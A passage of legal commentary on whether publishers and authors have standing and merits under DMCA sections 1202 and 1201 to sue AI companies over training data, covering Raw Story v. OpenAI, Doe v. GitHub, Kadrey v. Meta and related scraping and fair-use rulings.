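McMahon's judgment no longer has any effect, but the majority did not reject everything she wrote. A judge can still adopt her view that removing CMI without dissemination has no historical analogue when a plaintiff alleges only removal. In the Second Circuit, that view can no longer defeat standing when a plaintiff plausibly alleges that the removal involved unauthorized copying. Litigants can also still argue her distinction between protecting CMI and controlling copies, and Jacobs's objection depends on much the same distinction.

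The publishers' request for an injunction needs to be analyzed separately from their claim for damages, as it did before McMahon. Past copying can support damages, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT is likely to reproduce the articles in future, which McMahon had doubted. The publishers have a somewhat better argument for an order to delete the stripped copies, if OpenAI still has them.

Rakoff reached the same result as the majority on broader grounds. His view that an injury to property does not require publication fits the majority's decision, which found standing without dissemination. But he had also held that violating the CMI right was itself "the same kind of harm long recognized in copyright suits", a passage quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025). The majority declined to decide that question. Stein's April 2025 ruling relied on the same broad reasoning,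 which the appeals court has not endorsed.

The decision weakens Sprigman and Van Houweling's more ambitious challenge to standing in ordinary infringement suits, because the majority accepted allegations of unauthorized copying as enough for standing, at least at this stage.

### The case after the appeal

Wendy Greenlaw, Raw Story's publisher, called the decision a victory "for independent journalism and the news industry as a whole". She said technology companies should not build profitable businesses on journalists' work without permission or fair compensation. Her objection is to unpaid use, which McMahon had identified as the real grievance. OpenAI had not commented publicly when Faisal wrote on 5 December. Under the federal appellate rules, OpenAI has 14 days from the judgment to seek rehearing, which gives it until 18 December 2026 unless the court extends the deadline. Jacobs's dissent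 gives it an obvious argument for rehearing.

If the decision stands, OpenAI can still challenge the amended complaint on grounds that McMahon did not decide. OpenAI contends that the words "any person injured" in section 1203 require an injury beyond the violation itself. The publishers cite a 1998 Senate report to argue that Congress meant only to make civil remedies available. In his April 2025 ruling, Stein assumed without deciding that the statute required a further injury, and found that concealing or enabling infringement was enough.

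OpenAI can also dispute whether it had reason to know that removing CMI would conceal or assist infringement. Rakoff had found it hard to see how removing CMI from a private database could conceal anything. Raw Story and AlterNet respond that their point concerns what ChatGPT's users see. If ChatGPT reproduced an article with its byline and copyright notice, a reader could tell that OpenAI had trained on a copy of it, but might never know without them. This is a more plausible account of concealment, but it depends on ChatGPT reproducing the articles, and the publishers have little evidence that it does.

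Even so, the publishers' prospects before Stein look reasonable, because he accepted very similar allegations from the Center for Investigative Reporting. They also have evidence that many plaintiffs lack. Before McMahon dismissed the suit, OpenAI had given them copies of their articles as they appear in its training sets. They can check those copies for missing CMI and no longer have to rely on public reconstructions.

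## What the rulings mean for other suits over training data

McMahon asked whether an article stripped of its copyright management information (CMI) had reached anyone outside OpenAI. Rakoff asked whether the owner had lost a right over its CMI, and the Second Circuit majority asked whether the removal involved unauthorized copying. The table applies these tests to four things an AI company might do with an article. Answers marked "inferred" extend a judge's reasoning to facts that judge did not have to decide.

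| What the company does | Injury under McMahon's test? | Injury under Rakoff's test? | Injury under the majority's test? | Does section 1202(b)(1) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an article with its CMI intact | None that section 1202 addresses | Yes, from infringement (inferred) | Yes, from the copying (inferred) | No, because the CMI is still there |
| Copies the text with an extractor that drops the CMI, and keeps the result private | No | Yes | Yes, if the copying was unauthorized | Yes, if the company had the required knowledge |
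| Deletes the CMI from a copy it lawfully holds, without making a new one | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Left open | Yes, but the required knowledge is harder to show (inferred) |
| Gives a user an output that repeats the article without its CMI | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Probably, as a further copy (inferred) | Disputed |

When a company copies an article with its CMI intact, the owner has to sue for infringement, which requires copyright registration. Faisal read the appeals decision as a warning that companies can be liable for how they prepare training data. A company could respond by keeping bylines and notices in its training files, but it would still be just as exposed to infringement suits.

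The majority did not resolve the situation in which a company deletes CMI from a copy it lawfully holds. For example, a company might license a publisher's archive and then strip the bylines from the files. Software usually edits a file by writing a new version of it, so the publisher could often allege some copying. But if the licence allowed that copying, the publisher would need Rakoff's broader theory. This question will matter more as publishers sign more licences with AI companies.

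### Pleading a claim in the Second Circuit

A publisher suing in New York, Connecticut or Vermont, the states the Second Circuit covers, should first show that the AI company copied the publisher's works. In August 2026 a federal court in northern California dismissed *Tanzer v. Adobe* for lack of standing because the complaint gave too little reason to infer that the model was trained on the plaintiffs' works. ByteDance (2026), the defendant in a scraping suit in the same court, quoted the ruling as requiring facts that make the inference "plausible rather than merely possible". Lists of web addresses like those in the Raw Story and Intercept complaints can supply such facts.

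The complaint should then describe the removal as copying. Ideally, it would allege that the company saved the whole page, ran a named program on it and produced a second file without the CMI, all without permission. It should also address causation, because defendants can use Jacobs's dissent to contest it. In an April 2025 opinion for the Southern District of New York, Stein treated causation as a separate part of standing and found that the newspapers had satisfied it.

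Evidence of dissemination is still worth including, both to support an injunction and in case the copying theory later fails. For example, OpenAI had publicly posted a sample of WebText on GitHub, and Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and IGN, alleged that the sample contained hundreds of full-text copies of its articles.

On 15 December 2025, Judge Stein let Ziff Davis proceed with its claims under sections 1202(b)(1) and 1202(b)(3) (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein 2025). He again held that removing CMI resembled copyright infringement closely enough for standing. On the distribution claim, OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained the articles from ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's answers were public displays rather than distributed copies. Stein replied that if ChatGPT could produce such copies for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly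 produced them for others. He also pointed to OpenAI's terms of use, which purport to transfer ownership of outputs to users, and to the WebText sample's licence, which let anyone copy and distribute the data.

This is a much more generous view of outputs than McMahon's. The WebText sample might have satisfied even her, because OpenAI had released it to the public. Other publishers can search the sample for their own articles, but they may face a time limit. OpenAI argued that claims based on the sample came too late, and the only reason Stein did not consider that argument was that OpenAI first raised it in a reply brief.

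### Standing in California

The main appellate ruling outside New York concerns computer code. Programmers who published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two AI tools that write software. Their open-source licences generally let others reuse the code if they kept the author's name and the copyright notice. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without either, and gave examples that were "essentially verbatim".

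On 16 September 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that the programmers suing GitHub had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it ruled against them on the merits. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote the opinion. The standing ruling is compatible with McMahon's ruling on Raw Story's request for an injunction, since the programmers feared the release of their code to users and, unlike Raw Story, had examples of the tool reproducing it. A risk of that kind would not by itself support damages.

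A California trial judge had already taken a view close to the Second Circuit majority's. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had removed CMI from their books to hide its use of them in training. Judge Vince Chhabria held in March 2025 that the alleged copyright infringement was plainly a concrete injury, and let the CMI claim proceed. He did not require the plaintiffs to show that copies without CMI had been shared outside the company.

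### Whether a state court could hear the claim

Article III limits only federal courts, so a plaintiff who fails its test can sometimes sue in a state court instead. In *TransUnion*, Justice Thomas warned that the company's victory might simply send the remaining consumers to state courts, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act also allows suits.

A publisher almost certainly cannot bring a section 1202 claim in state court. Under section 1338(a) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, state courts have no jurisdiction over a claim arising under any act of Congress "relating to" copyrights. On any ordinary reading, section 1202 relates to copyrights because it protects copyright information and requires a link to infringement. This is true even if, as one could argue following Patry, it does not create a copyright right. Section 1203 also directs plaintiffs to a federal district court. A dismissal for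 lack of standing may formally leave a publisher free to sue again, but the publisher has no other forum for the same claim.

State law offers little help. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect equivalent rights. Contract law is more promising for owners who published under a licence, such as the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub*, who had two contract claims besides their DMCA claim. Most news sites would first have to show that the AI company had agreed to their terms.

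### Scraping claims under section 1201

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing technology, such as encryption, that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Website owners and video creators have begun to use it against companies that collect training data with bots. Like section 1202, it lets the owner of an unregistered work sue. The Federal Circuit also requires the plaintiff to connect the bypassing to infringement, but the Ninth Circuit does not.

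In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (April 2026), Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, a firm that defends technology companies, argue that *TransUnion* bars suits by copyright owners who complain only of unauthorized access, because that injury has no close historical analogue. They start from *MDY v. Blizzard*, the 2010 decision in which the Ninth Circuit allowed anti-circumvention claims without infringement. The court described the right against bypassing access controls as distinct from copyright's traditional rights, and noted that copyright had not historically let owners control access. The lawyers recommend the standing defence partly because it could end a case before expensive technical discovery.

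The Second Circuit has vacated Judge McMahon's dismissal of the Raw Story suit, but the majority did not decide whether a DMCA violation without copying is an injury. Most plaintiffs in training-data suits can avoid that question by alleging copying as well as access, because a bot collecting training data normally saves what it reaches.

Those plaintiffs have a better answer to Jacobs's objection than Raw Story had, because a company that respects an effective access control does not get the work at all. The lawyers also do not consider trespass, which has long allowed suits over unauthorized entry without proof of damage. That analogy is stronger for a plaintiff that runs its own access controls than for a creator who relies on YouTube's.

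A federal judge in Manhattan considered many of these issues on 31 July 2026, in Reddit's suit against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit had accused them of evading SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots out of its search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge found standing for an injunction because Reddit had alleged damage to its reputation and an injury to its own copyrighted posts that was closely analogous to infringement. Reddit lets users delete posts about sensitive subjects such as addiction, and scraping undermined that protection. For damages, the judge found that Reddit had plausibly lost profits because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence.

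Reddit's theory avoids the causation problem with Raw Story's complaint about unpaid licence fees, because Perplexity might have had to pay for a licence if it could not get past SearchGuard.

ByteDance disputes this kind of reasoning in a suit by YouTube creators, arguing that their alleged losses come from copying and training, not from the bypassing that section 1201 forbids. This seems too strict as a general rule, because Article III does not require the violation to be the last step before the harm. ByteDance is more persuasive about the particular losses. The creators claimed lost advertising revenue, but a bot that downloads a video does not replace a human viewer, and ByteDance probably would not otherwise have played more than 100 million clips through YouTube's ordinary player. The creators also had not identified a market for licensing their videos as training data.

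Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's section 1201 claim on the merits rather than for lack of standing. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI ignored its robots.txt files, which tell bots which parts of a website to avoid. Stein compared the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". He reasoned that a bot can reach the page without unlocking anything, so the files did not control access and OpenAI did not bypass them by disregarding them. For publishers that leave their articles open to everyone, this is a more serious obstacle than Article III.

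### Knowledge and removal

CMI plaintiffs with standing also lose on the merits, often because they cannot prove what the defendant knew. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* reports that in February 2026 the Second Circuit rejected a photographer's CMI claims against Shutterstock, an online image library, for lack of evidence that Shutterstock had the required knowledge. The court did so even though it set aside the judgment against the photographer on infringement. An AI company's choice of extraction software may help publishers prove intent, but it does not show that the company had reason to expect infringement to follow.

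The *Doe* litigation raised the separate question of how closely a copy without CMI must match the original. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, required the two to be identical and dismissed the programmers' DMCA claim in 2024 for not meeting that standard. The requirement is meant to distinguish between removing CMI from a work and creating a similar work that never had it. Critics object that a company could escape liability by making trivial changes.

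Miller affirmed the dismissal because Copilot creates new works that never contained CMI, rather than removing CMI from copies of existing works. On that reasoning, even an exact match may not be enough if the model generated the text afresh. The table therefore lists the last situation as disputed. In the Second Circuit, section 1202(b)(3) may be a better fit for a claim over an output, if the plaintiff can show that the company knew the CMI was missing.

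The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether removing CMI while preparing training data violates the statute. The panel held that the programmers had forfeited this "input" theory because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. CCIA, a trade group that had supported the defendants, overstated the result by subtitling its commentary, *Doe v. Github* (2026), "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also filed a brief, made a more limited claim in Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), which welcomed the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

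Defendants are already trying to extend Doe v. GitHub. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the decision the day after it was issued, against music publishers who accuse the company of removing CMI from song lyrics. OpenAI could similarly argue that the text-only file Dragnet produces is a new copy that never had a byline. Raw Story's best answer is its allegation that OpenAI first saved the whole page, CMI included, and extracted the text from that copy, so the allegation matters to the merits as well as to standing.

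### Fair use

Chhabria's later rulings in *Kadrey* show how a fair-use decision can defeat a CMI claim. In June 2025 he held that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, and two days later he granted Meta judgment on the CMI claim. Because fair use is not infringement, Meta could not have removed the CMI to conceal or assist infringement by training.

The plaintiffs might have replied that liability under section 1202(b)(1) depends on what Meta had reason to know when it removed the CMI, long before any court had ruled on fair use. But the statute requires the expected result to be an infringement, so Chhabria's reading seems right for a claim based only on training. It does not cover a claim that the removal would help a chatbot's users infringe. Stein relied on that possibility in the Ziff Davis case, so a publisher with good evidence of regurgitation could keep its CMI claim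 even if training is fair use. A publisher with little such evidence, like Raw Story, would be in a much weaker position because the same fair-use ruling could also undermine its standing.

Appeals courts may change the law on fair use before many of these cases end. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions. The Third Circuit has ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw content. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in AI suits almost immediately.

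The next decision in the suits against OpenAI is likely to come from Stein. In September 2026, the parties in the MDL asked him to rule on fair use and related claims without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers argue that unlicensed copying produces products that compete with their own. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein agreed on 6 November to accept 56 briefs from outside groups and had not ruled by 11 November.
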